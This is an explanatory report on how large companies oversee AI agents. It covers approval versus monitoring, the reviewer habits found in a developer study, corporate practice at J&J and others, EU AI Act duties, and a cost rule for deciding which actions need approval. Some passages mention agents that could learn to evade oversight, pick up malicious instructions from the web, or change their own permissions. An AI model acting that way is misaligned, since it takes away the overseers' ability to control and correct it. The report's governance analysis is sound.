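# Human oversight of AI agents in large companies and staff training for working with them

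## AI agents at work and the ways people oversee them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. The agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, without a person specifying each step. Large companies now use agents in IT, software engineering and other office work. Human oversight means the ways people monitor, check, intervene in or overrule that work.

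*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts chatbots, which produce one output per query, with agents, which take many steps with no person directly involved. A person can decide not to use a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may have changed something before anyone reads about it. The harms the paper lists include deleted files, unauthorised payments and leaks of private data.

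### One invoice, from instruction to payment

Suppose a supplier bills a manufacturer for 500 air filters at €24 each, but the manufacturer's purchase order lists a price of €21. An employee in accounts pastes both documents into a chatbot, which drafts a letter. The employee still has to look up the delivery, send the letter and correct the ledger.

With an agent, the employee writes one instruction, to settle the dispute on this invoice. The language model turns the instruction into a plan and calls software tools one by one to carry it out. The agent opens the invoice, fetches the order from the purchasing system and finds in the warehouse records that only 480 filters arrived. It calculates that the company owes 480 × €21, or €10,080, emails the supplier to explain the deduction of €1,920, releases the payment and closes the case. Nobody told the agent to check the warehouse records.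 Agents are useful because they can plan such steps themselves, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also makes it impossible for a company to test every sequence of actions in advance.

If the two firms had signed an amendment in the spring that raised the price to €24, and nobody had updated the purchase order, the manufacturer would owe €11,520. The agent would have underpaid by €1,440, even though its arithmetic was correct.

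In a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said that their firm was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" means the stage after experiments and pilots, and one department is enough to count, so the figure shows how many large firms regularly use agents somewhere, but gives little indication of how much of the work agents do. Controls appear to lag behind, as only 21% of the leaders in a 2026 survey by Deloitte, another consulting firm, reported mature governance of agents.

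### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of who supervises an agent mostly use two terms. A human is *in the loop* when the agent needs a person's approval before it can complete certain actions. In the filter dispute, the agent would prepare the payment of €10,080 and wait for somebody in accounts to release it. A human is *on the loop* when the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Payments would then go out all day while an employee followed them on a screen. Approval takes time for every payment, including the correct ones. Watching takes less time, but a mistake goes through unless somebody notices it quickly enough.

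The older of the two phrases has three origins, and they explain some of the confusion about what it promises.

A control loop measures something, compares it with a target, makes a correction and measures again, as an aircraft's autopilot does with its heading. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked how far designers should include humans in such loops. They described a flight as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a device damps oscillations too fast for any pilot to correct. Steering and navigation lie further out, and the outermost loop contains rare decisions such as diverting to another airport. They expected pilots to keep those decisions, for reasons that included legal liability and social pressure. They also asked whether an automatic system should make a change and inform the operator, or wait until the operator acknowledges it. The first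 option roughly corresponds to a human on the loop, and the second to a human in the loop.

Wiener and Curry already had evidence that people monitoring an automated system can miss its failures. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light while the autopilot held their altitude. The autopilot then disengaged and the plane began to descend. An altitude alert sounded and the instruments showed the descent, but the crew didn't notice and flew into the ground.

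In the debate about autonomous weapons, "human in the loop" came to mean that a machine needs a person's permission to act. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, defines human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot does both while an operator supervises and can override it. The report warns that where supervision is very limited, a weapon with a human on the loop is in effect out of the loop. The same warning applies to AI agents in an accounts department.

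Machine learning gave the phrase a third sense, in which people label examples or correct a model's outputs to improve the model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three senses now apply to the person who uses an agent. That user is supposed to prevent accidents and authorise consequential actions, and the user's responses may also serve as training data. These roles protect different things. An employee who rates the agent's emails after they have gone out is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but cannot stop any of those emails from being sent.

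### Four forms of oversight

Both phrases describe a person overseeing an agent as it acts, but people who work with agents regularly also describe a good deal of oversight before and after that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, without giving them a definition of oversight, and sorted the answers into four forms. All the participants were overseeing code, but each form has a counterpart in the filter dispute.

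**Control beforehand.** Before handing over any task, developers adjusted how much an agent could do alone, listed things it must never delete, and maintained a file that explained the project to it. One participant called this file the most important asset. In accounts, the company might bar the agent from paying out more than €5,000 without approval, and instruct it to look for contract amendments before disputing a price. Either measure could have caught the error over the filters.

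Some of the developers spent a long time configuring their agents, while others kept the default settings, and several felt that they had little real control. One used an agent that another team had set up and could not choose its model. An accounts clerk in a large company is likely to be in the same position. Written instructions also have limited effect, since one participant said that the agent sometimes follows them and sometimes goes off on a tangent. A payment system that blocks a transfer is a firmer control than an instruction telling the agent not to make it.

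In **joint planning**, the person and the agent work out an approach before execution starts. Developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and cut large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent still misunderstood, one developer wrote the crucial fragment of code himself. Another had learned from experience not to leave an agent alone on a big project, because it would make an important technical decision in one place and a contradictory one hours later. In the invoice example, the employee would ask for the plan first, see that it involves comparing the bill with the purchase order, and add that the agent must also read the current contract.

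That addition depends on the employee thinking of it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed, because an agent may lack information that is obvious to a colleague. Explaining everything doesn't solve this, because at some point the explanation takes more effort than the agent saves.

**Real-time monitoring** means following the agent's log of actions or its written reasoning while it works, and interrupting when something goes wrong. The participants rarely did it, and most never looked at the reasoning unprompted. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Stepping in was also frustrating. One developer found that a corrected agent did not get back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. In the filter case, an employee watching the agent would have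 to notice that it never opened the contract folder.

The researchers suspect that users rarely monitored the agents because the tasks were small and finished quickly. If so, the finding may not apply to an agent that works through a backlog of disputes for hours. It is still a concern for companies that plan to keep a human on the loop, because that arrangement depends on monitoring, which these experienced users mostly skipped.

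The form of oversight the developers talked about most was reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They read through the changed files, ran tests, tried out the software, or had another language model assess the result. How closely they looked depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. In accounts, a reviewer would open the closed case, compare the payment with the contract and find the missing €1,440.

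Reviewing the agent's work was slow. A participant who wanted to change a font size spent quite some time just understanding the agent's code. Corrections made review even slower, because the agent might change other parts of the program while fixing a fault, so the reviewer had to read everything again. A developer can usually review code before releasing it, but in accounts work an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. By the time a reviewer opens the closed filter case, the supplier already has the email and the wrong amount.

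The study is a limited guide to companies in general. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Developers elsewhere hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements, though the five who did described similar experiences. Nearly all participants had generous computing budgets, so cost hardly affected how they supervised agents. The division into four forms of oversight partly reflects the order of the interview questions, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call it an organising device. They chose heavy users at well-equipped firms because they reasoned that others would find oversight harder. That is plausible for staff in an accounts department, for example, but the study did not include any.

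### The shortcuts reviewers take

The developers had more output than they could read, so they used four rules of thumb to review it. One researcher initially saw these as risky shortcuts and the other as ways of coping. They eventually agreed that the rules were imperfect but necessary, and they argue that no user can follow everything an agent does. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the study, expect the same habits to weaken control as agents become more capable. The interviews can't show which view is right, because they record what developers said they did and don't measure reviewers' catch rate, the share of an agent's wrong or harmful actions that a reviewer stops.

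The filter dispute shows how each rule can fail. Some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, and one said he did not care what it did in between. But the agent may skip a contract check included in the plan, or run it on an old version of the contract. An employee who approved a sensible plan has a reason to feel safe but does not know what the agent did next.

Taking passed tests as proof that code is right is more defensible, because a test does check the result. One participant argued that with perfect tests nobody would need to read the code. Several others pointed out that this approach is only as reliable as the tests. In the invoice case, an automatic check that 480 × €21 equals €10,080 passes every time, even though €21 is the wrong price. To catch the error, the check would need the right price.

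Developers also skimmed summaries, file lists and the agent's stated reasons, and looked closely only where something seemed odd. This can catch obvious mistakes, such as a payment of €100,800, but it can miss an underpayment that comes with a plausible explanation.

The fourth habit was trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas, where the developer could not judge its work. One participant released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and was reassured when they agreed. But two agents can agree and both be wrong, as they would if both took the €21 figure from the outdated purchase order.

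## Why Johnson and Johnson and other firms keep people in charge of agent work

Johnson & Johnson (J&J), the American maker of medicines and medical devices, was an early public example of a large company using an AI agent in technical work and wanting employees to check it. Between January 2025 and mid-2026, its managers described how they select projects and what controls they want. They said less about why people should stay in charge, and some of the missing reasons come from outside accounts.

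### Johnson & Johnson, 2025 to 2026

Chemists usually make a drug molecule in a liquid, called a solvent. The solvent that suits the reaction often does not suit the next stage, in which the molecule has to crystallise out of the solution. Chemists then do a solvent switch, typically by boiling off the first solvent while adding the second. If they get the timing wrong, the product may crystallise too early and trap impurities, or some of it may stay dissolved.

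In January 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that J&J was using an autonomous agent to determine the best time for the switch. The National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade group, summarized the story in *Business Looks to AI Chatbots for Boost*, which attributes this description of the agent to J&J's chief information officer, Jim Swanson. Scientists had previously tested the conditions by hand over several rounds, according to another summary, AI Ireland's *AI Agents in Action*. The agent uses machine learning and a digital twin, which is a computer simulation of the process. Neither summary mentions a language model, so this may be an older kind of automation under a new name.

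AI Ireland also reports that J&J keeps oversight of its agents to guard against biased data and hallucinations, or invented output. Both concerns make sense in a chemistry plant. If most past records came from one family of molecules, an agent could pick the wrong moment for a molecule of another kind. It could also report a solubility figure that nobody had measured. NAM attributes a more modest claim directly to Swanson, that J&J was still improving how employees review the agents' output.

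By April 2026, Swanson was describing the use of AI with solvents in manufacturing as well as in drug discovery. He said at an event Erman covered for Reuters that AI helped determine the right time and temperature for adding them. The report does not mention who approves the timing.

J&J had meanwhile cut back its list of projects. *AI Insights from Big Pharma*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes about a year of broad experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. J&J then settled on a short list of projects in sales, drug development, supply chains and internal communications. The Wall Street Journal reported the change in April 2025 and said that 10% to 15% of the projects had produced about 80% of the value.

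Swanson told the investor Chandna, in an interview in *Gen AI Present and Future*, that a group had reviewed nearly 900 uses of generative AI and flagged ethical, regulatory and compliance risks. The review also helped the company concentrate on the projects with the highest impact, so safety was only part of Swanson's explanation for the cut. Those 900 were uses of generative AI in general, so the cut shows little about how J&J supervises agents. It does show that people at J&J make one decision well before any agent acts, because security and architecture experts examine each proposed use.

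In January 2026 Ajay Anand, a senior vice-president in the unit that provides business services to the rest of J&J, said the unit's work on agents was in the "very early stages". His team considers the people and the process before choosing the technology, he said in CDO Magazine's *How J&J Global Services Scales GenAI and Prepares for Agentic AI* (2026). Anand spoke only for his unit, and an engineering team elsewhere in the company was already building agents.

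That team was looking for a manager in the summer of 2026. Johnson & Johnson's advertisement, *Senior Manager, Agentic AI*, concerns agents that handle employees' requests for cloud computing services. The manager has to set up access controls, approvals, "human-in-the-loop workflows" and audit logs of what the agents did. This is the most specific description J&J itself has given, but a job advertisement describes what a company wants to build and may not have built yet.

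The same advertisement lists the measures of success the manager will report, including hours saved, cost, user satisfaction and the "containment rate", which in support work usually means the share of requests a system resolves without passing them to a person. The list has no measure of the mistakes approvers catch. The manager would therefore have to build human approval into the agents while reporting to senior leaders on how well the agents do without people.

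### What other firms have said

The British drugmaker GSK uses AI and conventional software for much of the sorting of reports of possible side effects but leaves medical decisions to specialists, according to Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*. The reports arrive by email, post and fax, and each one must be read, assessed for urgency and sent to the right specialist. Lisa-Ann Chiriseri, who directs the software for this work, described the arrangement as a better use of experts' time. She was speaking in a series presented by Cognizant, the supplier that helps GSK automate the work, so her account is unlikely to dwell on failures. Sorting and medical judgment are also not fully separate, because a system that marks a report as routine influences when a specialist sees it.

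Marco Argenti, Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, told CNBC in July 2025 that the bank would begin with hundreds of copies of Devin, an agent that writes software. He said software engineers would need to describe problems clearly and supervise the agents' work. Like Chiriseri, Argenti described a division of labour, and he gave little sign that he saw supervision as a defence against dangerous agents.

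Other companies have removed people from parts of the work. AI Ireland reports that at the credit rating firm Moody's, some agents check the conclusions of others, and they sometimes disagree about complex matters such as political risk. Analysts can use these disagreements to decide where to look. Cosentino, a Spanish manufacturer, gave agents the order-clearing work of three or four employees. It still monitors and retrains the agents, which is closer to keeping a human on the loop than to having a person approve each order.

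Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, and compared this to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

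### How errors add up

The technical reason to supervise agents is that their later steps build on earlier ones. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent whose task included the ordinary question of whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and carried on. In drug research, such a mistake can affect which tools the agent calls next, what evidence it uses and what it finally recommends.

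Small risks of error compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly 39 tasks in 100 would contain at least one mistake.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but companies tend to respond by assigning them longer tasks. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 95% of 50-step tasks would be free of mistakes. If a company then assigned 500-step tasks, the share would fall back to about 61%.

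Real agents do not meet the assumptions behind these figures. An agent can notice a failed step and repair it, and many mistakes do no harm, so the calculation can be too pessimistic. Mistakes also tend to cluster. In the dispute over the air filters, the agent took the price of €21 from an outdated purchase order and then did everything else correctly. Because of clustering, more tasks are completed without error than the formula predicts, but the tasks that fail may contain errors throughout. The 61% is best read as a warning about long tasks, and a company that wants a forecast has to measure its own agent's performance.

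The same arithmetic applies to people. An employee who is right 99% of the time over 50 independent steps finishes 61% of tasks without a mistake. This is why accounts departments required second signatures long before they used agents. The calculation supports checks on any long process, but it doesn't show whether a person, a second program or a locked payment system should do the checking.

Much also depends on the reviewer. If a reviewer checks each finished task and catches a share *c* of the flawed ones, the share of tasks that go out with a mistake is (1 − *p*ⁿ) × (1 − *c*). With 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, about 8% of tasks would go out flawed if the reviewer caught 80% of the flawed ones. If the reviewer caught only 20%, about 32% would, which is not much better than having no reviewer.

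Reviewers almost never catch some mistakes, however hard they try. The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an example in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online. A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedure in a factory. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. The company then compared several months of ratings across sites and found that one site had never received a "high". Checking single ratings more carefully would not have revealed this pattern. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the event low or medium, even in some cases that deserved a high rating.

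### Someone to answer for the result

Firms also keep people in charge so that somebody is responsible. In November 2026, Brice Dreamer, a consultant to drug manufacturers, told O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* that whoever signs a report is responsible for it. Dreamer also sees a difference between people in boardrooms, who expect fast change because vendors promise it, and factory staff, who sign the production records and have to face the inspector.

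A company is liable for what its software does even when no employee was involved. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

Accountability is a good reason to name a person who decides what an agent may do and who answers when it fails, but a weaker reason to have somebody approve every action. A manager can be accountable for a department without reading every letter it sends, if they chose the staff, set the limits and look at the results. Approving each action makes more sense where a signature already has a legal or professional meaning, as on a drug factory's production records.

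### Trust among customers and staff

*Many companies are struggling to fully trust AI at work* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that many companies find it hard to trust AI when no person is involved, and that lack of trust has become the biggest barrier to using it. Having a person check its work can make an agent acceptable to people who would otherwise refuse it. Dreamer told O'Connell that pilot projects stall when managers buy a tool but the staff who should use it do not trust it enough to change how they work.

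But people may trust a check that does not work. The quality team in Bhandari's example made the manufacturer confident in ratings that were wrong for an entire site. Dreamer worries about tools that are right 99% of the time, because users stop looking for errors in the other 1%. Trust is a good reason for supervision only if the people who rely on the check have some evidence of what it catches.

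Customers and staff may also want different things from human oversight. Klarna's customers wanted to be able to speak to a person, and having an employee approve the assistant's replies behind the scenes would not have let them do that. A factory chemist probably cares more about being able to see why the agent chose a time and overrule it than about having a conversation.

### What European law requires

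The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general duties of human oversight, but they cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. It classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

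Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These articles do not generally require a person to approve each action. A human on the loop may be enough if that person can intervene effectively. But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

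The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses covered from December 2027. Until the duties apply, people have a more limited safeguard under EU data protection law, which gives them a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

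A company cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes the guidelines as likely to influence regulators, although not strictly binding. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft, oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not affect whether a system is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would stay in the class even if a recruiter approved every rejection. Splitting the ranking among several smaller agents would not help either. The Act exempts some systems with minor roles, but Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that the exemption does not apply when the systems' joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

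*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The paper also raises the possibility that training by trial and reward could teach agents to evade oversight. It recommends starting with a complete inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, including the data it moves and the systems it connects to.

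### The draft rules for making medicines

Drugmakers must also follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules inspectors use to judge factories. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, have proposed an addition on AI, *Annex 22*. Its strictest rules cover "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They would allow only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft would exclude large language models from critical uses, even with a reviewer.

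Under the draft, a company could use a language model for non-critical work if qualified and trained staff were responsible for checking that its output was suitable. If the company tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the person might have to review every output.

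Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, and the final version may not keep its ban on language models. In February the EU's medicines regulator, EMA (2026), reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of the year. Industry groups wanted the annex to allow language models in critical uses, with suitable controls. The regulator then invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). The workshop's questions included how much human oversight is still necessary when automatic safeguards are in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

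The table applies both sets of rules to uses of agents in the EU.

| Use of an agent | Oversight duties in the AI Act | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Assessing a person's credit | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Acting as a safety component in a medical device | Yes, generally from 2 August 2028 | No |
| Settling a supplier's invoice | Not normally | No |
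| Handling employees' cloud requests | Not normally | Not unless it affects systems used in making medicines |
| Sorting reports of side effects | Not normally | No; EMA plans separate guidance |
| Timing a solvent switch in early research | Not normally | No |
| Timing a solvent switch in medicine production | Not normally | Yes; excludes a language model if the use is critical |

Most of the agent work that companies describe publicly falls outside these duties. The AI Act would not normally require a human overseer for J&J's cloud agents or Goldman's coding agents, but both companies want one anyway. The law is therefore a poor explanation of why people remain in charge of such work. The law matters much more for a company that plans to use agents in recruitment or lending, or on a drug production line.

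### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

Critics of human oversight suspect that its real function is to provide someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish named this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

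A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and failure to address the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

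Ben Green extends the objection to policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He finds that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting responsibility from those who chose it to those who operate it. Green would require institutions to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

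Defenders of named reviewers can accept most of this. Vasquez did have a duty to watch the road, and a company that abolished such roles would still have to decide who stops a failing system. The assignment is unfair because the reviewer lacks control, which companies can provide. A reviewer needs enough time and information to judge the agent's work, and the authority to refuse it without being penalised for the delay. Article 26 likewise makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers competence, authority and support. The draft Annex 22 adds monitoring of the reviewer's performance, which would alert a company early if the job was impossible.

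The reply succeeds only where a company has done these things. Suppose the accounts clerk in the filter dispute had to release 40 payments an hour and could not open the contract folder. The clerk could not realistically have found the amended price, and the signature on the €10,080 payment would mainly protect whoever designed the process. If the clerk had the contract on the screen, time to read it and the right to hold the payment, it would be fair to ask why nobody noticed the €24.

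## Deciding which agent actions need a person's approval

If a clerk has too many payments to approve, a company can hire more clerks or let the agent make some payments without approval. For the second option, the company must decide which actions the agent may take alone. Deloitte treats clear limits on what agents may do alone as part of mature agent governance.

### From a list of actions to four treatments

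The procedure starts with a list of every action the agent can take, including those nobody expects it to take. In the filter dispute, the list includes searching the purchasing system, reading warehouse records, emailing the supplier, releasing the payment and closing the case. If the agent's login also lets it edit suppliers' bank details, that goes on the list too.

The company then rates each action on four points:

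- how much harm a wrong action could do
- whether somebody could fully undo it at small cost
- whether its effects reach beyond the company
- how likely the agent is to get it wrong

Singapore's government offers the most detailed public guidance on these ratings. It launched the guidance at Davos in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the media and telecoms regulator, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It separates factors that make a mistake worse from factors that make one more likely. Access to outside systems is in both groups, because an agent that reads the web can leak data and can also pick up malicious instructions there. The framework also warns that a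 change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations. For example, an agent can quickly delete a purchase order from its own system, but the supplier may already have a contract.

Finally, the company assigns each action to one of four treatments:

- Forbidden: software blocks the action, whatever the agent's reasons.
- Approval first: the agent prepares the action and waits for a person.
- Allowed with monitoring: the agent acts while a person or a program watches, in time to stop or undo it.
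- Allowed with sampling afterwards: the agent acts, and a reviewer later checks a share of the records.

SAFR, a framework from Singapore's central bank, uses almost the same four outcomes. According to Fintech News Singapore, software between the agent and a bank's systems executes each proposed action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it through with a flag for monitoring. The central bank published SAFR in July 2026 as a proposal, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

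Companies also have to decide how to handle actions that nobody listed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then permissions, and sending whatever remains to a person. IMDA is stricter and suggests refusing new actions by default if no approval policy covers them.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a business software firm, used the procedure to sort its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to work on the remaining 10%, which include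 security changes. The case study shows that sorting requests this way is practical, and it reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences. It gives no error rate, so readers can't tell whether Dayos assigned requests to the right groups.

### The break-even rule

Ratings such as "high" and "low" don't show whether a particular review is worth its cost. A short calculation can.

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss it would then cause, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of one review, including the cost of waiting for it. Without review, the company loses *p* × *L* per action on average. With review, it pays *c* every time and still suffers the harmful actions the reviewer misses, which cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Approval is therefore cheaper when

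*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent changes settings in a company's ordering system. One change in 1,000 is harmful and costs $50,000, so the expected loss per change, *p* × *L*, is $50. A review costs $4, perhaps $3 for three minutes of an employee's time and $1 for the delay.

| Catch rate | Loss prevented per action | After paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $45.00 | $41.00 gained |
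| 13.6% | $6.80 | $2.80 gained |
| 5% | $2.50 | $1.50 lost |

The two lower rates come from research on people who supervise agents. Approval breaks even here at a catch rate of 8% ($4 divided by $50).

Over 10,000 changes, the agent would make about ten harmful ones, costing $500,000 in total. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $40,000. A reviewer who catches 5% of the harmful changes prevents $25,000 of the damage, so the company would be better off without the review. But this calculation only compares review with no review, and without review the company would still lose $500,000. It should look for a better check, limit what each change can affect, or consider forbidding the changes altogether.

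The cost of waiting depends on how busy the reviewers are. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a related choice, in which an agent that lacks information can keep searching or ask a busy person. In one example from the model, the agent should ask immediately if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, but only after six failed searches if it costs 60. Waiting until the next morning for approval can likewise make *c* much larger than three minutes' pay.

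#### Wrongly refused actions

Reviewers also refuse actions that were fine. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share *f* of the sound actions, and each refusal costs *W* in delay and repeated work, approval pays only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

With *f* at 1% and *W* at $300, wrong refusals add about $3 to the cost of each review, bringing it to $7. At a catch rate of 13.6%, requiring approval then loses 20 cents per action instead of gaining $2.80. At 90%, it still gains about $38. A company can't fix a weak reviewer just by telling them to refuse more, because refusing more of everything raises both *d* and *f*. Almost all the extra refusals will be of sound actions, since 999 in 1,000 actions are sound.

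#### Catastrophic losses

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, which is an average loss of $1,000 per action. If a reviewer catches 5% of the actions that would cause the loss, each review prevents an average of $50 in losses and costs $4, so under the rule the action needs a person's approval. But with review, the average loss is still $950 per action. If the action is worth only $200 to the company, the company should forbid it.

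The average loss is misleading here. With a 90% catch rate, the average remaining loss would be $100, and the action would appear worthwhile. But a company that loses $1 billion may not survive to collect the small gains from its other actions, and a patient harmed by a wrong dose does not benefit from the company's average. For such losses, managers should set a limit on the worst outcome they will accept and enforce it in software, regardless of the average.

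#### Numbers nobody knows

Few companies know any of these quantities well except *c*, but they can still check whether their uncertainty could change the decision. In the ordering system, a harm rate of one in 100 would make approval worthwhile at a catch rate of 0.8%, while a harm rate of one in 10,000 would require a catch rate of 80%. If the company can't tell which harm rate is closer to its own, it should measure *p* first.

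One way to estimate *p*, the probability that a proposed action is harmful, is to let the agent propose actions for a few weeks while specialists check them and carry them out. If they find no harmful action among *n* proposals, *p* is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless proposals, and supporting one below one in a million takes about 3 million, so testing cannot rule out rare disasters. The estimate also assumes that the specialists notice every harmful proposal and that conditions stay the same, but a new model or a malicious email can change *p* suddenly.

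### Sorting one company's actions

Suppose the manufacturer in the filter dispute makes medicines and has agents in accounts, IT and regulatory affairs. It might sort seven of their actions as follows, where "production database" means the live database the business runs on.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can somebody undo it? | Reach | Chance of error | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email to a supplier | Very small | Yes | None | Medium | Sampling afterwards |
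| Sending an email that disputes a bill | Medium | No | Supplier | Medium | Approval first |
| Paying a supplier | Depends on the sum | Sometimes | Supplier | Low | Approval first above a limit |
| Correcting one record in a production database | Medium | Yes, if the old value is saved | Usually none | Low | Monitoring |
| Deleting a table from that database | Very large | Slowly, from a backup | Perhaps customers | Low | Forbidden |
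| Submitting a document to a regulator | Large | No | Regulator, perhaps patients | Medium | Approval first |
| Changing its own permissions | Very large | Not what it did with them | Anything it can then reach | Unknown | Forbidden |

The break-even rule can set the payment limit. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and each review costs €4, approval is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds €4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5), or €800. An overpayment can't be larger than the payment itself, so the agent could make payments of up to €800 without approval, and staff could check a sample afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes spending above a limit, low confidence and irreversible actions in its rule for when an agent should turn to a person.

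The company needs a daily cap for each supplier as well as a limit on single payments, because the agent could otherwise settle an €8,000 bill in ten parts. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company in another IMDA case study, sets such limits for its payroll agent before each monthly run. The human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies the employees, the expense limits and a ceiling for the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside it. The director makes one careful decision a month, so nobody has to approve each salary individually.

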